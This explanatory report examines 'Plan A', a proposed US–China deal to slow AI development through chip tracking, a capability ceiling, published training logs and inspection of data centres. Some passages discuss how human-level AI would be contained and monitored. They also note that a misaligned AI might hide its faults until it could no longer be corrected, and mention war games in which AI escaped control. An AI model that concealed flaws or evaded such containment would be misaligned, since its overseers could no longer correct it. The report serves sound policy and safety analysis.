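| 2040 | Governments give AI systems limited powers of state, and superintelligence follows |

Like the MIRI agreement, the deal starts with hardware. The two governments would order the few firms that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and both would send auditors to check. Alexander thinks this is the easy part, because every firm involved is in one of the two countries or in a state that depends on one of them, though Taiwan and the Netherlands might dispute that they are dependent.

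The governments would next trace the chips already in use. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and sales records would lead to others. Plan A estimates that the governments would account for about 98.5% of the chips. Owners would then move them to licensed data centres, where monitoring equipment would show both countries what the chips were doing. Nobody has finished developing that equipment. Alexander thinks it would take a year or two, so the work would have to start before the deal was signed.

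Before resuming development, the parties would also need to know that spies could not steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. In *Plan A*, a follow-up list of unsolved problems, Larsen (2026) says the January 2030 date isn't essential, since the parties could stay paused for longer. But they would eventually have to agree on whether they could prevent theft.

The start date leaves less room for delay, because Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will have taken over all AI research by the end of 2028, before the deal in the story begins. Plan A says that it uses particular dates only because a story needs them, and that its authors want something like this deal soon.

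Other countries would join over the next year or two, forming a group called the Consortium. In return for following the rules, they would get data centres on their territory, access to the best models and a share of the wealth. Each government would regulate its own companies and could see what the others were allowing. Plan A leaves open how much power each member would have.

### Public research under a shared ceiling

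Data centres that serve customers would keep users' conversations private. Those that train new models would publish logs of everything they did, including designs, training methods and alignment techniques.

Kokotajlo expects publication to let outside scientists study safety on the real systems, stop companies from secretly building their own preferences into AI that millions of people rely on, and keep any firm or country from staying far ahead for long. It would also make cheating harder. A company audited once a month could do as it likes between visits, and it might persuade a small team of officials that dangerous training was harmless research. A rival company reading the same logs would have the expertise to recognize dangerous training and a motive to complain.

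Plan A would require the publication of better training methods, which MIRI would forbid. Companies could keep looking for new methods, and the Consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. But anyone running a hidden project could read about the new methods too. Most progress is therefore meant to come from more compute. The AI Futures Project told one reader that the plan deliberately expands compute and heavily limits algorithmic progress because algorithms would spread to covert projects and compute would not.

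Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would continue to train and sell models, but only below a ceiling on capability. Both governments would raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount.

They would probably settle its level by bargaining. Kokotajlo imagines a company, perhaps in China, that starts developing AI able to keep learning on the job. Such a system might improve very quickly, and existing alignment methods might fail on it. Other countries would see the work in the published logs. If the Chinese regulator thought it was safe, American officials would protest and perhaps threaten tariffs. Destroying China's data centres is the plan's last resort, and they would do it only over something much more frightening.

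Under this arrangement, governments would mostly permit whatever did not frighten a major power too much. This rule could work if the powers judge the danger correctly. Kokotajlo worries most that they will misjudge it and regulators will approve something dangerous. He thinks publication and a slower pace would help, but that any plan to build superintelligence carries this risk.

### The stop near top human ability

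Under Plan A, the ceiling on AI capabilities stops rising in the mid-2030s, when AI is as good as the best human experts in nearly every profession, and faster and cheaper. Plan A stops at this level partly because today's alignment methods might still more or less work there. If they failed, the data centres could still contain the systems. Their network connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, guards would search people for storage devices, and AI systems from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. Alexander says these measures would not contain a superintelligence.

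Governments would then set these systems to work on alignment. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably be too short for human researchers alone. He thinks a few years might be enough for a billion AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed, provided they were honest. A misaligned system might hide its faults until people could no longer correct them, so the first task would be to find out which systems to trust.

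Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that this would succeed. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of responses in thezvi's newsletter, quotes his prediction that people and AI systems working together would probably settle on wrong answers. Soares suspects that the right answer is to give up on reaching superintelligence with anything like present methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. His objection is hard to test in advance because it depends on how people would treat unwelcome evidence after working on the plan for years.

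Plan A predicts faster change in these years than in any earlier period. In its scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032 and 2033. Payments to every citizen replace lost wages, starting at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices.

Growth this fast could upset the deal by itself. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise by a factor of 1.25 (2.5/2) each year, and by a factor of about nine over ten years. The plan therefore limits each country's economy to one doubling a year through tradable permits for compute, and confines AI-driven industry to special zones that all parties monitor.

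Larsen concedes that mainstream economists expect growth of about 3% a year to continue, and calls the group's own economic model "relatively scrappy". Slower growth would make it easier to keep the two economies in balance. It would also shrink the payments meant to help people accept losing their jobs, which would weaken one reason for voters to support the deal.

In 2040, once researchers are sure that the AI systems share human goals, governments let them control a few powers that people might misuse, such as the launch of nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep making policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, although Alexander says this timing is mainly for the sake of the story. He thinks that if the trusted systems advised waiting until 2100, people should wait.

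### Why China might sign

Alexander thinks Chinese leaders would share the American fears about rapid change, social disruption and extinction. They would also gain from an enforced tie, because China is losing the race.

Kokotajlo is more cautious. He thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control seriously now and believe that time is on their side. If both views persist, he expects them to refuse a deal. More incidents like the attack on Hugging Face might change their minds about the danger. They might also conclude that the American advantage in compute will keep the United States ahead until superintelligence arrives, which would make even a six-month American lead frightening to them.

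He tentatively thinks the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because the side that is ahead is more inclined to think things are going well. Roussel and colleagues' model suggests the opposite, but in that model the leader keeps its advantage, whereas under Plan A the United States would lose much of its lead.

Chip smuggling could prevent a deal even if both governments wanted one. If China doesn't know where its smuggled chips are, it can't prove that they aren't in a secret project. Kokotajlo therefore wants the United States to either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

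Some critics doubt that any terms would satisfy both sides. The newsletter thezvi quotes two of them. Yishan thinks China might accept equality with the United States in AI but would reject any agreement that made American superiority permanent. Prakash adds that the United States will insist on staying ahead. In thezvi's view, terms would be hard to find, but many agreements have looked impossible until a crisis made both sides want one.

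Kokotajlo makes a similar argument from the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union became allies only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. They planned the war together while Soviet spies were stealing American nuclear secrets. He also cites about 100 war games run by his group, in which the players representing the two countries quite often agreed to unplug their data centres. They usually did so too late, for example after a superintelligent AI had escaped control. This suggests that fear can bring rivals together, but it is weak evidence about real Chinese leaders. Larsen's list of questions that still need research includes how the Chinese Communist Party would see the deal.

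### Why the deal can't last indefinitely

Alexander thinks the parties must get what they want from the deal within a decade or two, partly because agreements decay, as the Iran deal and New START did. A government might also have hidden a small share of its chips. According to Alexander, the authors calculate that a secret project using those chips would need more than ten years to produce a decisive advantage, which is reassuring only if the deal has achieved its aims by then.

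The falling cost of training also limits how long a slowdown could last. Once a university laboratory has enough hardware to train dangerous AI, inspectors would have to look for a few scattered computers, and governments that didn't trust each other could no longer make a reliable deal. Alexander adds a reason that isn't in the main text of Plan A. Advanced AI might protect people from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers, so at some point further delay would make people less safe.

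Plan A would also let the pause continue for as long as alignment remained unsolved. These two commitments could conflict. If researchers were still unsure about alignment in 2045, each further year would help them but would also increase the chance that the deal collapsed or a hidden project succeeded. Governments would then face pressure to accept weaker evidence of safety. How soon this happened would depend on how quickly such deals weaken, and Larsen wants a more serious study of past agreements to find out.

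### What happens if the deal collapses

The longer the deal lasts, the more compute the world has when it ends. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, compares this to people who stop a fire at the city gates and then fill the city with wooden structures to study the fire. If they lose control of it, it will spread much faster than it would have before. From about 2030, Plan A stops most software progress just before an intelligence explosion, while allowing a huge increase in the hardware that could power one.

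The authors project that compute will grow by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 0.7 means fivefold growth. Davidson uses the middle of the later range:

- By the start of 2033: 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 orders of magnitude, or roughly 100-fold growth.
- From then until 2040: 0.7 + (6 × 0.2) = 1.9 orders of magnitude, or roughly another 100-fold.

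Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about 5 times faster. A hundredfold increase would make it 5² = 25 times faster, and a 10,000-fold increase 5⁴ = 625 times faster, which he rounds to 600. If the explosion would have taken a year in 2030, it would take 365/25, or about 15 days, in 2033. In 2040 it would take 365/625 of a day, or about 14 hours.

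All of these inputs are guesses. Depending on the later growth rates alone, the explosion could be about 240 to 1,640 times faster by 2040. Larsen estimates the effect of compute slightly differently, with a tenfold cut making the explosion 6 times slower (80% range: 3.5 to 8). The table applies these figures to Davidson's case and to a hidden project with 1.5% as much compute as the project that would have needed a year.

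| Change in speed for each factor of ten in compute | One-year explosion if the deal collapses in 2033 | If it collapses in 2040 | Time for the hidden project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 30 days | 58 hours | 10 years |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours | 19 years |
| 6 | 10 days | 7 hours | 26 years |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours | 44 years |

Revising Plan A's estimate of how much compute matters cannot resolve both the worry about hidden projects and the worry about the deal collapsing. If compute matters less than Plan A assumes, a collapse is less dangerous, but a hidden project finishes sooner. The reverse is true if compute matters more.

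The shortest times in the table are probably too short. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, let alone compared several across a 10,000-fold range of compute, and some experiments may take a fixed time no matter how many chips are available. The 2033 figure also depends on hardware growing about twice as fast as it does now. If total compute grew only at the rate that Epoch AI estimates for chip sales today, it would increase 16-fold in three years, and the explosion would take seven or eight weeks instead of two. But after ten years the increase would be about 10,000-fold, the same as in Plan A, so Davidson's concern would apply to any long agreement that let hardware grow at its present rate.

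Banned methods would accumulate along with compute. Researchers would have published many methods that the Consortium had banned, and a cheater could use all of them at once. The number of companies and countries with enough chips would also grow through the 2030s. Each would have to worry that another might reach superintelligence within days, which would give it a reason to go first. This is Fearon's problem of the two gunslingers, but with more parties and less time to react.

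Whether the overhang is reason enough to reject Plan A depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Davidson points out that someone who already puts the chance of extinction at 99% has little to lose from a faster intelligence explosion. But if someone puts it at 10% and expects limits on compute to prevent an explosion without a deal, Plan A might create the disaster it was meant to prevent.

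Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% with no deal, 2% if the deal holds and 50% if it collapses. The deal then reduces the risk only if its chance of collapse is below (10 − 2)/(50 − 2), or about 17%. If the risks are instead 80%, 2% and 95%, the deal reduces the risk as long as its chance of collapse is below about 84%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why people who agree about the overhang can still disagree about Plan A.

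### Advancing through software instead

Davidson's alternative is to freeze hardware and advance slowly through software. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, and companies would improve their methods using the compute they already had. If the deal collapsed, far less unused computing power would be available to drive an intelligence explosion.

The main drawback is that the resulting systems would probably be harder to align. With plenty of compute, developers can run very large models that reason in readable text, called a chain of thought, which people can check for signs of deception. With less compute, they might have to get the same ability from smaller models that reason in "neuralese", streams of numbers that people can't read. Davidson accepts that this matters a great deal, but replies that researchers will have to learn to align such systems eventually, and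 that in his version weaker AI with readable reasoning would help them do so.

Software is also easier to steal than hardware. If a new method makes training ten times as efficient and a hidden project copies it, the project's chips become ten times as useful. Davidson suggests better security, methods that work only at large scale, and software designed to run badly on hardware outside the legal projects. None of these would be easy to guarantee. Prolonged software progress could also eventually make a university's computers enough to build superintelligence, which Alexander gives as a reason not to let the deal last too long.

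Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but he would start with software because it is easier to change course afterwards. Governments could add data centres later if unreadable models proved too dangerous. If they started with hardware and inspection proved unreliable, they would have to demolish valuable data centres and factories, which few would want to do.

This is a good argument about hardware, but software progress is also hard to reverse. Governments could demolish data centres, even if reluctantly, but they have no way to make people forget a method. Starting with software keeps more options open only if companies can keep their best methods secret, which would be hard to combine with Plan A's requirement to publish everything.

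### China's larger share of compute

Davidson's other main worry is the balance between the two countries. Under Plan A, each country would keep roughly its pre-deal amount of compute in storage, safe from its rival, while most new data centres would be open to destruction. He gives these shares:

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored compute, matching levels before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% |
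| All compute in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |

Under the deal, the American advantage over China would fall from 10:1 to less than 2:1. The shares before the deal are projections, but they are fairly close to Epoch AI's estimates of the current split. China would also have caught up in algorithms by reading all the published research.

If the deal collapsed and both sides kept their new data centres, China would have a much better chance of winning the race than it has today. If they destroyed the data centres, the old ratio would return, but China would still know the latest methods and probably how to make the best chips. Davidson thinks China's industrial strength might then make it dominant, and that a Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator. He still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

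He would prefer a version that preserves more of the present balance. But China's larger share is a large part of what it would gain by signing, and Yishan doubts that China would accept anything less than equality. To keep its ten-to-one advantage, the United States would have to offer China something else of similar value.

### How the authors answer, and what they would change

Davidson raised the overhang in his comments on a draft of Plan A, before it was published. Kokotajlo describes a similar danger, that a project one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month from it in 2033. His answer is the principle of reversibility. If the deal broke down, each side would destroy the other's new data centres, which would return both to roughly their old levels of compute. This works only if governments would carry out the threat, and Davidson doubts that they would.

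In the list, Larsen goes further towards accepting the criticism and proposes a version of Plan A that would hold back capabilities mainly by limiting compute rather than algorithms. Larsen says this would be easier to enforce than the published version. Larsen also asks how much software progress would slow if governments restricted only the largest experiments. If it would slow very little, the limits on algorithms might not work, and Larsen says the parties might have to limit compute overall. The safety of the published plan therefore depends on an empirical question that its authors haven't settled.

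Other items on the list concern politics. Larsen asks whether a milder deal could keep most of the benefits, for instance by having companies publish a filtered version of their research. He also asks whether the two countries should limit AI-designed weapons. A limit could give an advantage to a cheater who built such weapons in secret, but without one the countries might start another arms race.

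Kokotajlo also now thinks Plan A's story should perhaps have begun with the United States regulating its own companies, and turned to a deal only if China then raced ahead. Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts of the plan, argued that domestic concerns might drive AI policy more than rivalry does, and Kokotajlo partly agrees.

One rule he suggests would require frontier companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and training. Research now gets perhaps half, so the rule would cut research compute by a factor of 2.5. If Larsen's estimate for an intelligence explosion also applies to ordinary research, progress would slow by about 50%, the top of the 25% to 50% range that Kokotajlo expects.

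He thinks China would catch up only a little, because Chinese companies copy many of their ideas from American ones and would have less to copy. But if the American lead is only about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, even a partial slowdown might use up much of it over several years. The rule's advantage is that officials could check the 80/20 split without understanding the research, and an American government could impose it without waiting for China to sign a deal.

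## Finding hidden data centres and banned research

A deal deters cheating only if each side expects to catch the other in time. Inspectors would have to find the AI chips, check what the declared ones are doing, and watch for research that needs few chips. Governments could start counting chips with existing methods. Engineers are still prototyping the equipment for checking what chips do. To detect research that needs few chips, governments would depend mainly on what people tell them.

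*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led study, rates how well governments could verify several kinds of agreement today and after five years of serious effort. The rating rises from "no" to "yes" for rules on what data centres compute, which a slowdown and a moratorium both need, but only from "very limited" to "limited" for rules on AI-enabled weapons.

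They deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms might improve quickly, that armies and spy agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too. The "yes" is still a forecast about equipment that nobody has installed on a large scale.

| What inspectors need to know | Usable now | Still in development | What a state has to reveal |
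|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Factory and sales records, satellite images, inspections, informants, signal-delay checks | A shared register of nearly all chips | The number, location and owners of its chips |
| What declared chips are doing | Company records, audits, power readings | Tamper-resistant monitors and re-running of sampled work, one to five years away | Workloads, and possibly code and users' data |
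| What researchers are doing | Publications, interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Reliable lie detectors and AI auditors that keep secrets, with no date | Who its researchers are and what they work on |

### Finding the chips

Inspectors would start at the factories that make AI chips. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, so its production records would cover most of the world's supply. Inspectors would then use sales records to trace the chips to their buyers.

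These records have already failed once on a large scale. A factory can know exactly how much it has made without knowing who is really buying it. IFP's *The H20 Problem* recounts how Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing, in breach of American export controls. TSMC made the dies and faced a fine of $1 billion. Huawei's best AI chip at the time used two dies, so it bought enough for about a million chips.

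Chips are harder to trace after their first sale. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Kondi did this without a government's legal powers, so a government could presumably find more.

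But governments haven't always tried. Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries bought an unknown number of chips through a gap in the American rules, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026). The US Commerce Department's guidance on the gap let buyers keep running the chips and didn't require sellers to check their customers more closely.

Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms use remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Under a treaty, inspectors could find the remotely used chips in the countries that host them, but they would need China's help to find the smuggled ones. Grunewald notes that Nvidia's chief executive insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, while lobbying to sell more chips to China. A treaty would therefore need someone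 other than the seller to audit the sales records.

Regulators can also check where individual chips are. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* calls location verification a key proposal for enforcing export controls, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* compares three methods. On-site inspection works well but costs a lot. A video tour is cheaper, but the operator could stage it or fake it with AI. The third method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message from a trusted server.

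Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A signal from a server in Singapore to a chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, therefore takes at least 45 milliseconds to get there and back. If the reply arrives in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. Locating chips this way is fairly cheap because existing chips already have a way to authenticate themselves. However, the method only confirms declared locations, so it can't find undeclared chips, and it reveals little about chips in transit or in storage.

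Governments would look for undeclared sites by their physical signs. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Analysts can search satellite images for the substations, cooling equipment and heat that come with such a load, and compare a region's electricity use with its known industry. These methods work much less well for small clusters. The 16 chips that the MIRI draft would leave unregistered draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

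Scher and colleagues would add challenge inspections, in which one side demands to visit a suspicious site, along with intelligence work and whistleblowers. They expect intelligence agencies and domestic police to share the search, so each country would have to help find chips on its own territory, including any its companies or officials wanted to keep.

### How much a hidden 1.5% could do

Plan A estimates that governments could account for about 98.5% of existing chips, but this is a judgement, and the people who made it disagreed. The AI Futures Project's supplement *Covert AI Projects* estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China started a competent effort a year before the deal, and that the United States carried out Plan A's policies competently.

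The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100 equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the project later. That is about 0.75% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029 in Plan A's story. A hidden share of 1.5%, or about 3 million, is therefore slightly worse than the top of the group's range.

The supplement measures the hidden chips as a share of the world's stock, but Astral Codex Ten describes the 98.5% as the share of China's chips that American auditors could see. If China has 10% of the world's chips, hiding 1.5% of the world's total means hiding 15% of its own.

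Epoch AI's estimates for China imply that the world had roughly 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If the stock has grown at the same rate as chip sales, about 2.5-fold a year, it is now about 50 million, and 1.5% of that is 750,000. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. In a year, the hidden chips could perform

750,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 9.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

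The table repeats the calculation for smaller hidden stocks and compares the results with the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP and with the largest known training runs of 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Hidden share | Chips | FLOP in a year | Time to reach MIRI's cap | Time to match the largest runs of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the world's chips | 50,000 | 6.3 × 10^26 | 14 hours | 290 days |
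| 1.5% of China's chips | 75,000 | 9.5 × 10^26 | 9 hours | 190 days |
| 0.75% of the world's chips | 375,000 | 4.7 × 10^27 | 2 hours | 39 days |
| 1.5% of the world's chips | 750,000 | 9.5 × 10^27 | 1 hour | 19 days |

Even the smallest of these stocks could break MIRI's cap in less than a day, so locating nearly all the chips would not be enough to enforce it. This calculation assumes that all the hidden chips work together, which would make them easier to find, because 750,000 H100s would draw about 525 megawatts. Newer chips need less electricity for the same work, but a project of that size would still need hundreds of megawatts.

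Governments would also probably start with more than 1.5% of the world's chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, or about 1.5% to 8% of the world's stock at the time. Many are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, and China could declare them if it knew where they were.

### How long a covert project would need

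Plan A predicts that a project with few chips would be slow, so it doesn't require inspectors to find every chip. In one branch of its story, a covert project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents, or 0.5% of the roughly 100 million used legally for AI research.

A 200-fold cut in compute is about 2.3 tenfold cuts. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold cut makes an intelligence explosion six times slower. If so, an explosion that would take a year with all the legal research compute would take the covert project about 62 years (6^2.3). The group's range of 3.5 to 8 times slower gives about 18 to 120 years.

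Better algorithms could shorten this greatly. The next table shows this effect and the chance that the other side would find proof of the project before the project finished. The table uses a 20% chance of finding proof each year, which is an illustration and not an estimate.

| Gain in efficiency | Time the project needs | Chance of detection before it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 years | Nearly 100% |
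| 10-fold | 10 years | 90% |
| 100-fold | 1.7 years | 32% |

In the earlier example of a cheater who expects a prize worth 1,000, deterrence required a 92% chance of timely detection. A tenfold gain in efficiency would lower the chance to just below that level, and a hundredfold gain would lower it much further. At Epoch AI's best guess for the current rate of progress, unrestricted research would produce a hundredfold gain in two years. The limits on algorithms in both plans would therefore give inspectors more time to detect cheating, as well as slowing AI progress.

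One reader of the AI Futures Project's list of open problems thinks the hidden chips would be enough for a far more dangerous project. By one estimate, the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, about the same as one H100 chip. If researchers knew how to build an AI as efficient as the brain, 1.5 million hidden chips could run more than a million human-level minds. Estimates of the brain's speed vary by several orders of magnitude, and nobody knows how to build such a system. Plan A's limits on algorithms are meant to keep such methods out of reach, but the reader pointed out that a covert project might discover a banned method itself.

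Hardware wears out, which would hurt a slow project. If chips last about five years in heavy use, a ten-year project would have to replace all of them at least once. By then inspectors would be watching the factories, so replacements would be harder to get than the original chips.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

The simplest rule for a declared data centre is that it may run finished models but not train new ones. During training, chips constantly send each other updates to the model's parameters. When a model answers users, most of the traffic in and out is text, which is much less data. Inspectors can therefore learn a good deal about what a data centre is doing by measuring the volume of traffic, without reading it.

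Plan A's *Verification Plan* would remove the fast network that connects racks of chips. Inspectors could then limit traffic on the slower network that remained. A limit of 10 megabytes a second for each rack, for example, would probably be enough for answering users. At that speed, an update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take 28 hours to send, whereas ordinary training sends updates every few seconds. But developers have found ways to train with smaller and less frequent updates. If their results on medium-sized models carried over to the largest ones, the limit might slow training only about tenfold.

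Re-running samples of the work would give stronger evidence. Network taps would copy all data entering or leaving a rack and record a hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy. Inspectors would then pick jobs at random, and a separate computer would repeat each one with the same model and input. If the results differed, the chips might have been doing something else.

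Inspectors would need to check only a small sample. If they re-ran one job in a thousand, an operator who disguised 1,000 jobs would have a 63% chance of being caught, and one who disguised 5,000 would have a 99% chance. A training run on a trillion tokens processes a million times as much text as a million-token conversation, so it would be hard to disguise as a few ordinary jobs.

AI chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, which could cause false alarms. Software can make the chips repeat a calculation exactly, and Thinking Machines, an American AI company, says this reduces performance by about 5%.

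*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a verification system for governments that don't trust each other. It separates recording evidence from examining it, which happens on computers with no outside connection. Neither side has to trust a chip supplied by the other, but guards and inspectors would have to make sure that the equipment was wired as agreed.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes a pilot the hardware company is building to test network taps and re-running on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The company is also developing memory wipes, which would erase the results of any secret training on a rack. Its first wipe test took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes of memory unwiped. Designers have since proposed faster methods, but for now a data centre that wiped its racks every day would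 have almost no time for other work.

Estimates of when this technology will be ready differ partly because they refer to different equipment. Alexander's estimate of one or two years is for monitors that engineers would add to existing data centres. The UN Scientific Advisory Board asked its experts about built-in hardware mechanisms that rival states could rely on, and their answers ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

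Putting monitors only in new chips would not solve the problem quickly. If every chip made from now on had a perfect monitor and the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chips without monitors would still make up 16% of the stock after two years, about ten times the share that Plan A expects to stay hidden. The board suggests adding tamper-detecting power meters and traffic monitors to existing hardware, which could show how heavily the chips were being used but not what they were computing.

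A halt would be easier to check than a slowdown in this respect, because any large training run would be a breach. Under Plan A, companies would keep training models, so inspectors would have to tell permitted methods from banned ones. This is one reason the plan would make companies publish their training logs. Even training and running a model are becoming harder to tell apart, because in much recent training a model produces answers and then learns from the best ones.

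### Research that needs few chips

Developing a better training method may require only a few chips, and satellites and power meters won't detect the work, so governments would have to watch the researchers. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. Each state would have to identify its leading researchers and let foreigners question them.

Changes in what researchers publish can also hint at secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that the silence probably meant a secret weapons project, and he was right. This clue would be of little use in AI today because the leading companies already keep their best methods secret. If all AI research were public, as Kokotajlo and colleagues want, a well-known researcher who stopped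 publishing would stand out.

Insiders are more likely to expose a large project than a small one. If each of 500 staff had a 0.1% chance of informing in a given year, and they decided independently, the chance of at least one informant would be 39% a year and more than 99% over ten years. But the Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people for well over a decade before a senior insider defected, so the chance per person in a closed state may be far lower. Relying on insiders would also make American violations more likely to come to light than Chinese ones, because American staff could talk to journalists or members of Congress at much less risk than Chinese staff would face for informing.

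The AI Futures Project hopes new technology will help, and calls the most promising ideas "AI Silver Bullet" technologies. One is an AI auditor that could examine a laboratory's files and report only whether it had found a breach. Another is a reliable lie detector, which would let officials ask leaders and scientists directly whether they knew of a covert project. In Plan A's story, such tools make governments very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists.

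Nobody has built either tool to the standard a treaty would need. A reliable lie detector would also be dangerous, because a government could use it to find disloyal officials or dissidents. The AI Futures Project acknowledges downsides but favours faster development, provided it happens in the open and no single government or company controls the result.

### Evidence that officials can explain away

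The AI Futures Project's estimate of what China could hide counts only unambiguous evidence as detection. Inspectors would more often find something odd that might have an innocent explanation, such as a delivery that doesn't match the records or a factory that uses too much electricity.

How worrying such a finding is depends partly on what people already believed. Suppose an alarm has an 80% chance of going off in a given year if there is a covert project and a 20% chance if there isn't. After one alarm, an official who had put the chance of a project at 5% should raise it to 17%, and one who had put it at 50% should raise it to 80%. Both have reasoned correctly, but the first will probably ask for more information, while the second may want to retaliate.

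Combining several kinds of evidence can settle such a disagreement. Three separate alarms would raise the first official's estimate from 5% to 77%, but only if the alarms are independent. A power reading and a heat image of the same building may not be, because both could be misleading for the same reason.

A recent dispute over Chinese models shows how difficult detection can be. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reported that six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group contained number patterns matching Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States restricts from export to China. Developers start training by filling a model with random numbers, and traces of these survive in the finished model. Will DePue, who wrote the report, searched for the hardware that would reproduce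 them. Tests on real Blackwell chips confirmed the match for two of the models.

This work needed no one's permission, because the companies had published the models. As DePue says, the traces show how the developers created the starting numbers, which supports the conclusion that they trained the models on Blackwell chips but does not prove it. The traces also don't show where the chips were, and a Chinese company might have smuggled them in or rented them abroad. American officials who already suspected smuggling will take the traces as confirmation, while a government that wanted to avoid a quarrel could accept that the chips were rented.

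Officials may also have reasons to ignore good evidence. In Plan A's hypothetical failures, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to the companies they oversee and leaders convince themselves that the risk is small. A government might also withhold an accusation to protect a deal it values or to avoid exposing one of its spies.

Governments could limit this discretion by agreeing in advance which findings require an inspection, how soon it must take place and what happens if the other side refuses. The MIRI draft similarly treats any training run above the cap as a breach, whatever its purpose. But automatic rules also apply to false alarms. A faulty sensor could trigger an unnecessary inspection, and could even start a crisis if the rules required retaliation.

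### What inspectors could learn

Harack and colleagues describe a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which a state may have to become less secure to prove that it is complying. How much security it loses depends partly on who supplies the inspection equipment. When inspectors re-run a data centre's work on their own computer, they can be sure the test hasn't been rigged, but the computer might leak secrets.

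Engineers could limit that computer's outside connection to perhaps 1,000 bits a second. At that speed, stealing a model with a trillion parameters would take about 250 years, but stealing a page of notes on a new training method would take less than half a minute. The limit would protect the model much better than the ideas behind it, and a rival might value the ideas more.

If the data centre's owner supplied the computer instead, the secrets would be safer, but inspectors could check only what they saw from outside, such as how much data went in and how much came out. In principle, a mathematical technique called a zero-knowledge proof could show that a calculation followed the rules without revealing its contents. In one small experiment, the proof took more than a million times as much computing as the calculation. Inspectors could ask for proofs of only a tiny random sample, but it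 isn't clear that this would be practical for large models.

Harack and colleagues propose that simple single-purpose devices record what happens in each data centre, and that a shared data centre that both governments have checked examine the records. The shared centre could report whether the work broke a rule without showing either government the work. The UN board also suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. It warns that the privacy features in the newest chips, which some developers already use for similar purposes, would probably not withstand an attack by a state.

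Military data centres would be the hardest to include. Harack and colleagues think that methods of this kind could cover even secret work, but an army would have to believe that the equipment held no hidden transmitter. If governments exempted military sites holding 1.5% of the world's chips, the exemption would be as large as the gap that inspectors are supposed to leave under Plan A.

The chip register would be sensitive too, even though it contains no research. It would show each government how far ahead or behind the other was, and its list of large data centres could be used to choose targets. Plan A accepts this exposure because it depends on each side being able to destroy the other's new data centres. But a government that feared a surprise attack would have a reason to leave some sites off the list even if it had no plan to build superintelligence, and from the outside those sites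 would look the same as a covert project.

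## Punishing a breach: sanctions, sabotage and destroying computing power

Even good inspections won't deter a government from cheating if the worst it expects is a protest. The punishment has to outweigh what the cheater hopes to gain, and the cheater has to believe beforehand that its rival would carry it out. Meeting both requirements is hard because the most damaging punishments, such as bombing data centres, are also the most dangerous for the government that orders them.

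### From a complaint to an air strike

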